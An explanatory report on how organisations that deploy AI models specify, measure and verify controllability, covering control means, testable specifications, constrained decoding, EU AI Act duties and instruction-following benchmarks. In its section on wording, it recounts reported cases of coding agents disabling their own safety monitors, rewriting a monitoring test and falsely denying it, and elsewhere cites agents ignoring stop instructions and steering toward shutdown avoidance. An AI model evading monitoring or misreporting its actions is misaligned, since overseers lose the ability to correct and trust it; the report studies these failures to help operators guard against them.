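# Controllability of deployed AI models: how operators specify it, measure it and verify it

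## What controllability means for an organisation that deploys a model

The controllability of an AI model is the degree to which a given party, using given means, can make the model behave as required and keep it behaving that way across the situations it will encounter. It matters most to organisations that build products on models they did not train. An insurer or a bank usually rents a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write replies to the text it receives) from one of a few companies. The insurer or bank then writes instructions for the model, connects it to company records and makes it available to customers. It is responsible for what those customers read, but it controls only some of the things that affect the model's replies.

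Take an insurer that sells home and travel policies and wants an assistant on its website. The assistant will answer questions, look up a customer's policy and, through a link to the payment system, refund premiums. The insurer has five requirements:

1. The assistant discusses only the insurer's products.
2. It never promises a payout.
3. It writes at a plain reading level.
4. It passes complaints to a human.
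5. It makes no refund above 100 euros without approval.

A product manager could write that list in ten minutes. It is much harder to determine whether a given model will meet it, and some requirements are harder to check than others. The plain-language requirement applies to every reply, the refund requirement concerns a single action in a payment system, and the payout requirement is broken if the model promises a payout even once.

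### Who holds which means of control

Three parties influence the assistant's behaviour. The developer trains the model and sets the rules that no customer can change. The operator, here the insurer, builds a product on the model and configures it. The user is the policyholder who types a question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls these three parties its model's "principals", and its operators build on its API (the interface through which a customer's software exchanges text with the model).

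EU law uses the word "operator" much more widely. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this broad term lets the regulation set common provisions for everyone in the supply chain while each role keeps its own duties. The insurer comes closest to the Act's "deployer". It may also be a "downstream provider", which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in its table of terms as a provider that builds a model, its own or a supplier's, into an AI system. An insurer's lawyers and engineers can therefore mean different companies by "operator".

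Only the developer controls the original training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, separates interventions that change the weights from interventions at deployment, which change the context in which fixed weights operate. Operators do most of their work at deployment, and their main tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before the user's messages. The insurer's system prompt would name the company and set out the five requirements. But a system prompt only makes some replies more likely than others, by an amount that depends on how training has shaped the model's response to instructions.

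Examples work in the same way. The operator adds a few sample questions with good answers, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Sampling settings apply after the model has assigned a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. They determine how the surrounding software chooses among these, for instance by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random from the likely ones. An operator can use them to make replies more uniform or more varied, but not to give the model a rule about refunds.

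Tool permissions restrict the model from outside. For example, a payment system can reject every refund above 100 euros that lacks a staff member's approval code, whatever the model writes. Fine-tuning and activation steering act inside the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples the operator has chosen, which changes its weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and, while the model runs, adds a vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word.

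How many of these controls an operator can use depends largely on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

| Means | Developer | Operator on a closed model | Operator on an open-weight model | User |
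|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Only as a service the developer offers | Yes | No |
| Activation steering | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes, beneath the developer's own rules | Yes | No; at most saved preferences |
| Examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the user's own messages |
| Sampling settings | Yes | Those the developer exposes | Yes | Rarely |
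| Tool permissions | For its own tools | For the operator's tools | For the operator's tools | Only where the product asks for consent |

The customer of a closed model thus has no direct access to the weights or activations, and can fine-tune the model only on the developer's terms. The customer also cannot control changes to the system. Hoscilowicz describes an arrangement in which the provider keeps the weights and the software that runs them, can monitor for misuse and can update its safeguards over time. Hoscilowicz counts this as a gain for security, since attackers lose the same access. However, the assistant's behaviour can shift in a week when the insurer has changed nothing.

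The insurer also cannot see everything that affects a reply. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the developer's rules rank above the operator's and the operator's above the user's. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, so a reply can reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom has a full view of the others' constraints. When the assistant declines to answer a harmless question about cover for prescription drugs, the insurer may not be able to tell whether its own prompt or one of the developer's rules caused the refusal.

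### A relation with four terms

The claim that a model is controllable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can control which behaviour, by what means and in which situations. A vendor's assurance that its model is highly controllable specifies none of these. The insurer may well be able to use the system prompt to keep the assistant's language plain when customers ask short questions about travel cover. But if a customer pastes in two pages of policy wording and asks what they mean, the reply may drift towards the legal register of that text. Fine-tuning might keep the language plain where the prompt did not. Who is asking matters too, since a user who wants a simpler explanation should have some control over the reading level but none over the refund limit.

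After the insurer has filled them in, it still has three separate questions to answer: whether the model can produce the behaviour at all, whether it produces the amount asked for, and whether it does so every time.

Suppose the insurer measures reading level with a formula that estimates the years of schooling a text demands, and wants a score of 6. One reply at 6 shows that the model can reach that level for that question, but is little evidence that it will match other scores the insurer requests. The model might return a 9 when the insurer asks for 6 and an 8 when it asks for 4. Asking for a lower score would then lower the reading level, but the scores wouldn't match the request, and the insurer could correct for that only if the error were consistent. A model whose replies average exactly 6 might also range from 3 to 11, so that some customers can't follow what they read. A sales demonstration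 usually shows that the model can reach the requested level, but not how accurately it follows different requests or how much its replies vary. Methods for controlling models tend to rest on untested assumptions about all three, according to *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple that found controllability fragile and highly dependent on the setting.

The ban on promised payouts involves no amount to get right, and any decent model can write a reply without such a promise. The only difficulty is doing so "every time". Suppose 99% of replies comply and failures are independent. A conversation of ten replies then has a 0.99^10, or about 90%, chance of containing no promise, and about 950 of 10,000 such conversations contain at least one. Real failures cluster around particular questions and phrasings, so the same failure rate per reply would probably affect fewer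 conversations. That would be little comfort if the question that triggers the promise is the one people ask after a burst pipe.

### The older sense: a human can step in

Engineers used the word "controllability" before language models came into wide use, and in a narrower sense. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, included it in ISO/IEC 22989, their 2022 vocabulary for AI. As worded in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a glossary for one of the bodies' working groups, controllability "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". ISO/IEC (2022) call a system heteronomous if it operates under outside intervention, control or oversight, and autonomous only if it can modify its own intended domain of use or goal without them. In these terms, an assistant that answers customers all night with nobody watching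 is automated but still heteronomous as long as someone can step in.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024), builds a framework on that definition and sets two conditions. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that it moves from one state to another. The controller acts through "control points", which can be as simple as a switch. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed, is in an "out of control state". For the insurer, the relevant states might be "answering", "waiting for approval", "handed to staff" and "stopped". A screen could show each conversation's state, with a button for taking the conversation over.

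This older sense is one case of the four-term relation. The party is the controller, the means is the control point, and the behaviour is stopping, handing over or changing course. Two of the insurer's requirements depend on it directly, because a complaint can reach a human only if the system can hand over a conversation, and a refund of 150 euros can wait only if the system has a state for holding it. It does little for the other three. For example, a switch can't make an assistant use plain language, and a supervisor who takes over a conversation after the assistant has promised a payout is too late to prevent the promise.

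The two senses are closer than they look, because ISO/IEC also carry over a general engineering definition of control, which is to monitor the output, compare it with the expected output and correct it when the two differ. The newer sense, which research on language models mostly uses, concerns how closely the output can match expectation before anyone has to correct it. At the scale of a customer-service desk, this is what matters in practice. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) still ties controllability mainly to human agency and oversight, but it also holds that people should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene repeatedly.

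Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, apply the older sense to agents, models that act through software tools over many steps. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when no such signal is present. The second ISO condition is uncertain for agents, as it never was for a machine with a switch. A stop instruction to a language model often arrives as more text, so whether the model stops depends on how it behaves, and stopping has a success rate. Li and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, through 900 high-risk tasks, each with a control condition attached. The agent continued the forbidden course of action in 63% of them. Two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many failures, the agent's output acknowledged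 the restriction, but its next steps still pursued the forbidden goal.

Those rates do not apply to an insurer's ordinary traffic, because the researchers drew their tasks from a pool they had generated with adversarial prompting techniques. But the rates are a reason for the insurer to put its stop button in the software around the model, where pressing it ends the process, and to rely less on an instruction telling the model to stop.

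### Capability, good values and resistance to attack

Capability is what a model can do, and buyers easily mistake it for controllability. Several of the insurer's requirements concern things the model can do but shouldn't. For example, a model may be able to give competent advice on pension tax, but the insurer wants it to decline the subject and return to home insurance.

Measurements show the same separation. Hoscilowicz tested versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring, and added a short suffix to each prompt that either encouraged such behaviour or forbade it. With the forbidding suffix, a base model of 30 billion parameters, which had no training in following instructions, showed the behaviour in 25.35% of valid replies, compared with 4.23% for an instruction-trained model of 4 billion parameters.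 The benchmark is small and another model did the scoring, so Hoscilowicz does not interpret differences of a few points, but this difference is 21 points. Among the instruction-trained versions, larger models were no harder to control.

In the 30-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, the unwanted behaviour fell from 81.69% under the encouraging suffix to 2.82% under the forbidding one, while refusals on safety grounds rose from 12.68% to 19.72%. Part of the improvement therefore came from declining the task. This would matter to an insurer, because refusing to answer a policyholder's question about her deductible avoids making a promise but is still not the required behaviour.

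An organisation needs to be able to control a model even if the model has good values. This is the central claim of Li and colleagues, who argue that a model may be safe on average and still fail to yield when someone with authority tells it to stop or change course. For example, a customer might tell the insurer's assistant that water is coming through her ceiling and ask whether she is covered. If the assistant tells her not to worry because the policy will pay, the reply is kind but breaks the second requirement. Some of the research that Neumann and colleagues reviewed suggests that this conflict is common, because models align more reliably with values that the developer has built in, such as helpfulness, than with values that somebody else specifies. A model can also be controllable but badly aligned, as it would be if it followed every instruction from a dishonest insurer, including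 one to talk customers out of valid claims.

Robustness to attack concerns people who want the model to misbehave. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and legitimate users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour that the rules forbid. An assistant could meet all five requirements in a month of honest conversations and then approve a 900-euro refund for a customer who falsely claims to be a branch manager with authority to waive the limit. The responsiveness that lets the insurer shape the assistant with a paragraph of text also lets the customer manipulate it. An old-fashioned menu of fixed answers cannot be manipulated this way, but the insurer also cannot get it to explain a clause in simpler words. Vulnerability to attack counts against controllability only if the range of situations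 includes attackers. If the insurer includes hostile customers in that range, as any company that pays out money should, it also has to establish that the assistant is robust to them.

### The price of finding out after launch

Suppose the insurer tests the assistant informally, is satisfied and launches it. Six weeks later, a review of transcripts shows that the assistant promises payouts in a small but steady share of conversations about water damage. Some customers will have acted on those promises by booking a hotel or throwing out a carpet that the claims assessor needed to see. The insurer can either pay claims that the policy does not cover or refuse to honour what its own assistant told customers with damaged homes. It also has to find the other affected conversations by reading or searching every transcript since launch.

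Then it has to fix the fault. The usual first step is to edit the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues note that companies often make such edits reactively and tend to evaluate prompts by trial and error. They warn of a "false sense of control" when people treat the text of an instruction as a proxy for the behaviour. If no wording brings the rate low enough, the customer of a closed model can ask for fine-tuning, if the developer sells it, or have every question about a claim answered with a fixed text or by a member of staff. It can also switch to another model, but then it has to check everything on the list again, because what the insurer had learned about reading level and complaints applied only to the old model.

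The five requirements carry different risks, most of which the insurer can work out in advance. A refund limit built into the payment system is easy to enforce and does not depend on the model, although the assistant may still tell a customer that a larger refund is coming. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the assistant can exceed it, and the insurer then loses the money. Missed complaints are worse in one respect, because nobody at the insurer sees them until the customer writes to a regulator or a newspaper. Off-topic answers and hard-to-read prose do slower damage, and the insurer might reasonably tolerate a certain rate of both.

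The insurer could have chosen any of these remedies before launch by changing its plan. It could have left refunds out of the first version, scripted the answer for claims, or used an open-weight model instead of a closed one. If it makes the same choices after launch, it also has to pay compensation. If it has to withdraw the assistant altogether, the calls go back to a telephone desk that it may already have cut to pay for the project.

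## Writing required behaviour as a specification that can be tested

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough that two people who read the same reply will usually reach the same verdict on it. The insurer's five sentences are not yet that precise. For example, "It writes at a plain reading level" leaves open how plain, in which replies and how often. For each requirement, the insurer has to specify the behaviour, the situations in which it applies, the readout (the function that turns a reply into a number or a verdict), the tolerance, the success rate, the cost of a failure and the exceptions. These decisions can differ widely between requirements, as reading level and the ban on promised payouts show.

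### Reading level: a formula can score it

The best-known formula for reading level is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which counts in years of American schooling:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A reply with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 5.6, close to the insurer's target of 6. A reply with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 12.3.

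A specification that sets a readability score must also fix how the software counts numerals. The reply "Your deductible is 250 euros." scores 7.6 if the software counts "250" as one syllable. It scores 17 if the software counts the five syllables of "two hundred fifty", although no customer would find it hard. The specification should also leave out very short replies, where one long word dominates the score. Such scoring faults are common. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), a study of data extraction, first counted ten correct answers as errors because of differences such as the one between "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc". Thirteen real errors remained once the scorer ignored case and punctuation.

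The formula also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. A reply that omits the exclusion for unoccupied homes will probably score better than one that explains it. As well as scoring the reply, the insurer needs to check that it includes every condition that affects the answer.

An average can hide complete failure in one situation. If customers paste in policy wording in 4% of conversations, the assistant could answer all of those in legal prose and still reach 96% overall, so the insurer should require the same success rate for each kind of question. The formula's constants were fitted to English, so replies in other languages need a different measure. A failure does little harm here, usually leading to a repeated question or a phone call, so the insurer can accept one in twenty. The insurer should exempt clauses that a customer has asked to see word for word, and the software has to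 remove them before computing the score.

### Promised payouts: someone has to judge

"It never promises a payout" is hard to apply when grading transcripts, even though it seems clearer than "plain". "Your policy will pay for this" is a promise. "Claims like yours are usually paid" is close enough to one that a customer might act on it. "Go ahead and book a hotel" doesn't mention payment, yet it could cost the insurer more than either of those statements. But "Your policy covers burst pipes, subject to these conditions" only describes the product, and "We approved your claim on 3 March" is a fact if an assessor did approve it.

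The insurer can specify that a reply fails if a reasonable customer could take it to mean that the insurer will pay, or will probably pay, for a particular loss, unless an assessor has already recorded that decision. The specification should also include what the assistant does instead, because an assistant could satisfy the ban alone by refusing every question about claims. The assistant should explain the cover, make clear that an assessor decides, and offer to open a claim.

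A keyword search would measure this poorly. It would catch "we will pay" but miss the hotel example, and it would wrongly flag "I can't promise that we will pay". The insurer needs people to grade replies using a written guide with many borderline examples. When two graders disagree, the definition is often at fault, and the insurer can revise it before testing starts. A second model can take over some of the grading later if its grades match the human graders'.

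No finite test can show that the assistant will "never" fail, so the insurer has to choose a maximum failure rate, which it can base on the cost of a failure. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations about claims each month, and a mistaken promise costs 2,000 euros on average. One failure in 1,000 conversations would then cost 20,000 euros a month. If the insurer is willing to lose 2,000 euros a month, the maximum is one failure in 10,000 conversations. If each conversation has ten replies and failures are independent, that allows about one bad reply in 100,000.

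| Part | Plain reading level | No promised payout |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers in plain language and keeps every condition that affects the answer | Does not lead a customer to expect payment for a particular loss; explains the cover and offers to open a claim |
| Situations | English replies of 50 words or more, scored separately for short questions, pasted policy wording and complaints | All replies, with separate tests for emergencies, demands for a yes or no, and long conversations |
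| Readout | Flesch–Kincaid grade with a fixed rule for numerals, plus a check for missing conditions | Verdicts of two graders who use a written guide |
| Tolerance | A grade of 7 or lower; no missing conditions | None; a disputed verdict counts as a failure |
| Success rate | 95% of replies in each situation | At most one failing conversation in 10,000 |
| Cost of failure | A repeated question or a phone call | About 2,000 euros, and a customer who relied on the promise |
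| Exceptions | Clauses quoted on request; notices required by law | Decisions that an assessor has already recorded |

The insurer should worry about the payout column. Confirming a rate that low would take far more graded conversations than most companies can afford, so the insurer may want to consider whether the model should answer such questions at all.

### How wording changes the result

The insurer writes the specification for its testers and the system prompt for the model. Copying every requirement from the specification into the prompt can make the model follow them less accurately. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined now-old versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that average accuracy on stated requirements dropped as the prompt stated more of them, especially for smaller models. But requirements left out of the prompt were more likely to regress when the developer updated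 the model. Of these, 5.9% regressed by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated requirements. A sensible compromise is to state in the prompt only what the model does not do by default, and to test every requirement, including those the prompt leaves out.

The wording of what remains in the prompt also matters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking*, built SynthDCB, a set of simulated homes, cars and phones in which an agent operates devices and a program checks the outcome. In one experiment, they gave nine models 314 tasks in eight styles. The template style was stiff and complete, as in "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%." The direct, concise, polite, conversational and folksy versions kept the number, as did a version with an irrelevant remark about the lamp's looks. Only the implicit version left it out, saying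 "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer."

Direct wording gave the best average results and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 7.0 percentage points over the template. Irrelevant remarks did little harm to most models, folksy phrasing did some, and implicit wording did by far the most. The success rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, fell by 36.3 points (44.7% in relative terms) from template to implicit instructions, which implies a drop from about 81% to about 45%.

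The checking program still required 20% after the instruction had stopped mentioning it, so an agent that dimmed the lamp to 30% followed the instruction but still failed. Such a failure is not disobedience. Astra's accuracy on individual device settings fell by less, 22.8 points, because it still got parts of many tasks right. An operator creates the same problem by accident whenever its specification contains a detail that its prompt omits. If the insurer's testers require a grade of 7 and the prompt specifies only "clear language", some of the failures they record will be due to the insurer's incomplete prompt.

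Misunderstanding the form of the answer can make a model look even worse. On tasks that asked for a list of matching devices or spaces, Astra succeeded 4.3% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra 85.5%. But 129 of Astra's 132 failed attempts contained the correct list plus one extra answer. Zhu and colleagues trace the extra answer to an intermediate lookup that the agent treated as another question. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that Astra couldn't compile a list, and might buy a different model when a clearer output instruction might have been enough.

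Vague wording is more dangerous when it affects a safeguard. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), citing the company's report, says both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

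The fullest press account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to gather employee feedback from a Slack channel and told it not to post there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first treated safety alerts as exempt from that rule, and a subagent to which it had given part of the work warned against silencing them. The agent then changed course and had the alerts suppressed.

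The other case, which The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates three days later, involved a GPT-6 Astra agent that was copying code from another project. It had an instruction never to disable the monitor. When it handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying, and both agents then took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked, the agent falsely said it had removed nothing.

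The wording was partly at fault, but clearer human instructions might not have prevented either case. The Sol agent had first read the Slack rule correctly, and the Astra agent itself changed "never" to "as appropriate". OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is investigating whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company listed no affected outside parties.

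If the insurer tells its assistant not to message staff at night, it should add that the rule does not cover complaints or safety alerts. It should also cut "as appropriate" from "Pass complaints to a human as appropriate", or list the cases in which the assistant should not pass one on. When one agent delegates to another, the software should copy the restrictions word for word. The operator should keep the acceptance test, which determines whether the assistant may go into use, where the agent cannot edit it.

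Careful wording helps against people who want the model to misbehave. In *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter*, Gibson (2026) reports an experiment in which Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh strengthened the security prompts of coding agents. The change cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%. The rate for attacks spread over several messages also fell substantially, from 75% to 46.88%, but nearly half still succeeded.

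### What ordinary software can enforce

Conventional software can enforce a requirement if it can use data it already has to check whether the requirement is met before any harm occurs. It can enforce the refund limit because the payment system records both the amount and the approval. The insurer should still specify the limit carefully, since a cap of 100 euros per refund would allow two refunds of 90 euros each. Conventional software can't enforce the payout ban, because whether a reply breaks it depends on what a sentence means to the person reading it.

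Most requirements can be divided between the two:

| Requirement | What software can enforce | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the insurer's products | The assistant can search only the insurer's documents | Whether a reply strays into other subjects that the model learned in training |
| No promised payout | Customers get a fixed text whenever a question carries the label "claim" | Whether the label is right |
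| Plain reading level | A program scores each draft and sends back those above 7 | Whether the simpler draft is still accurate |
| Complaints go to a human | The label "complaint" opens a case for staff; a button does the same | Whether an angry message gets that label |
| No refund above 100 euros without approval | The payment system rejects the refund, and adds up earlier ones | Whether an 80-euro refund is due, and what the assistant tells the customer about it |

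The labels in this table depend on structured output, which means the model produces a small JSON record instead of free text. JSON is a standard format of named fields and values that other software can read. A schema lists the permitted fields and the values each may take. The insurer's schema might have a field "topic" that can only be "claim", "complaint", "refund" or "other".

An operator can ask for this format in the prompt and hope, or it can use constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how model providers do this. They compile the schema into a grammar which, at every step, determines which tokens (words or word fragments) may come next. The software then excludes all others. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) the probability that the model gave to token t, the new probability of a permitted token is

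p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p(s) over all s in A)

and every other token gets zero. The output therefore conforms to the schema, provided that the model finishes it and the provider's software supports every rule in the schema.

The method can also hide how unlikely the model was to choose any permitted value. Suppose the model gives "claim" a probability of 0.06, "other" 0.02 and the remaining 0.92 to words that the schema forbids, perhaps the beginning of a question to the customer. After rescaling, "claim" has a probability of 0.75, and the resulting record looks as definite as any other. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that naive versions of the method push models towards output that is valid in form but worse in content.

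Measurements of tool calls, the structured requests through which a model operates other software, support this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ordinary and schema-constrained output in four model families. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time without the schema, and adding it changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. A valid call can still be wrong, for example when a refund request has every field in place but names the wrong customer.

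A schema can even cause an error. For example, the insurer might cap the "amount" field at 100 euros as a second safeguard. If a customer is owed 150 euros, the model cannot write that amount and may write 100 instead. The payment system accepts this because it is within the limit, so the customer loses 50 euros and nobody sees an error message. It would be better to let the field hold the true amount, add a "needs approval" status and let the payment system enforce the limit.

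Constrained decoding can work poorly on large schemas. In the prompt-only experiments of *ExtractBench*, 39% of errors were faults such as stray commas and cut-off records, which constrained decoding ought to eliminate. But each provider supported only part of the JSON Schema standard, and on complex schemas the constrained mode sometimes lowered the share of valid output. The insurer's four-value topic field is simple enough that it should avoid this problem, but a claims form with nested lists might not.

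Enforcing a rule in software thus changes what has to be tested. If every question labelled "claim" gets a fixed text, the insurer no longer has to measure how often the model promises a payout in those conversations, but it does have to measure how often claims questions get the wrong label. That is easier to grade because a label is either right or wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats behaviour as a property of the model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation software together. A change to any of them can alter the result, so the insurer should test them in combination.

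### What operators are owed, and what they owe

The insurer may not see every layer of the "prompt stack" that Neumann and colleagues describe, and the developer can change its own layer at short notice. Since the insurer cannot write a specification for instructions it has never seen, it can instead specify and test the replies from the whole stack, recording the model version and date with each result.

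Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. Some studies report that stating values explicitly in a prompt reduces unsafe output, while others find that models fail to act on the stated values. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2025 US executive order on AI in federal agencies nevertheless treat system prompts as something governments can inspect or regulate. Neumann and colleagues warn that such policies, too, may create a false sense of control. An insurer's compliance department should be equally wary of accepting a well-written prompt as proof that the model will follow it.

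Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. In the terms used here, the provider must set the readout and the required success rate before it sees the results. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

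Article 26, in turn, requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use. Deployers need some kind of specification to meet these duties, because staff can't notice that a system has stopped working as it should unless they know what it is supposed to do.

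These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The insurer's assistant would probably not be high-risk even then, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and the assistant only answers questions about home and travel policies. But the "situations" line of a specification can have legal consequences. If the insurer later lets the assistant price life cover, the assistant becomes high-risk, and Article 25 can place the provider's duties on the insurer.

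Other provisions apply whatever the risk category. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. It also protects trade secrets, so the insurer can't count on seeing the developer's system prompt.

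The protection a developer provides beyond what the law requires depends on its terms and sometimes on a technical detail. OpenAI warns customers in its documentation page *misalignment monitoring* that the monitoring can miss problems, and tells them to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. For the models covered, protection depends on the interface. OpenAI monitors requests through the Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the request preserves its context in certain ways. Otherwise the customer can receive an alert and has to act on it. This monitoring doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks still apply. The insurer's engineers may have chosen an interface long before anyone wrote a specification.

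## Measuring whether a model follows stated instructions

With a specification written, the insurer can start counting how often a model meets it. A test of instruction following needs prompts that contain instructions, a grader that decides whether each reply satisfies each instruction, and a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a travel policy in at most 80 words, without bullet points and with the word "deductible" in it. A 70-word reply that mentions the deductible but uses bullet points follows two of the three instructions. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the verdicts, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

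result for the prompt = v₁ × v₂ × v₃

and this reply gets 0. The score per instruction is the share of all instructions that the model followed. The score per prompt is the share of prompts in which it followed every one, and it is usually much lower. Operators mostly need the second, because a customer who reads a promise of payment in beautifully plain language has still read a promise.

### From IFEval to the tests of 2026

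This format became standard with IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Human graders are slow and expensive, and a model used as a grader can be wrong, so IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can check. It covers 25 types of instruction, including a minimum word count, a required keyword and a ban on commas. Its 541 prompts combine these instructions with ordinary writing tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, followed 83.57% of the instructions overall and followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts.

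Even checks this simple can fail a reply that follows the instruction. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score. The program checks eight versions of each reply, with and without the bold marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the reply if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score per prompt to 79.30%. But the loose score can pass a reply that is too long, because deleting a line may bring it under the limit.

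Other IFEval instructions hardly constrain the model. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with an answer in fewer than 487 words, a limit that almost any sensible answer would meet even if the model ignored it. *LiveBench* (2024), a broader benchmark, kept 16 of IFEval's 25 instruction types and dropped those that do not reflect real use.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that IFEval stopped being informative once models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types of checkable instruction, usually called constraints. One requires the reply to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50%. IFBench remains in use, for example in Artificial Analysis's model comparisons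 (*All evaluations*).

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved the test closer to a real conversation. In 1,245 of its tasks, a model playing the user talks with an assistant for four to ten turns (each a user message and its reply) and states one to three IFBench constraints along the way. The model under test writes only the last reply, which has to satisfy every constraint stated so far. Another 1,471 tasks use plain-language criteria, such as keeping a persona or a tone. The median task of this kind has six criteria, and other models judge most of them. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied everything in at least one of eight attempts.

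| Model | Met every format constraint | Met every plain-language criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 60.1% |

Developers have since released newer models, so these scores will date quickly. The ranking is also hard to interpret because the Gemini and Claude models ran with reasoning on, writing out intermediate working before replying, while the Qwen and Gemma models ran with it off. In a separate comparison, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the format constraints, above the Claude Opus 4.6 score in the table. Xu and colleagues also counted empty replies as failures. On the format tasks, the five proprietary models produced 246 of the 249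 empty replies, about 4% of their total replies, and some providers return nothing when a filter blocks a prompt.

About a third of the plain-language tasks have a system prompt, which makes them the closest to the insurer's situation. In one, the system prompt described a social-media adviser whose knowledge of trends ended in early 2023 and required it to acknowledge this if asked about later events. After four turns of ordinary work, the user asked what was popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the playful tone, included an emoji and presented its advice as the very latest. A program could confirm the emoji, but only a reader could notice that the model had not acknowledged its cutoff, which was the most important requirement.

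### Code graders and model judges

A program gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it can check only what appears in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) adds that the text doesn't show whether a model followed instructions about process, such as reading each file individually. For example, the insurer might tell its assistant to look up the customer's policy before answering. The assistant could skip the lookup and still give a correct reply by luck, so the check has to use the log of its tool calls.

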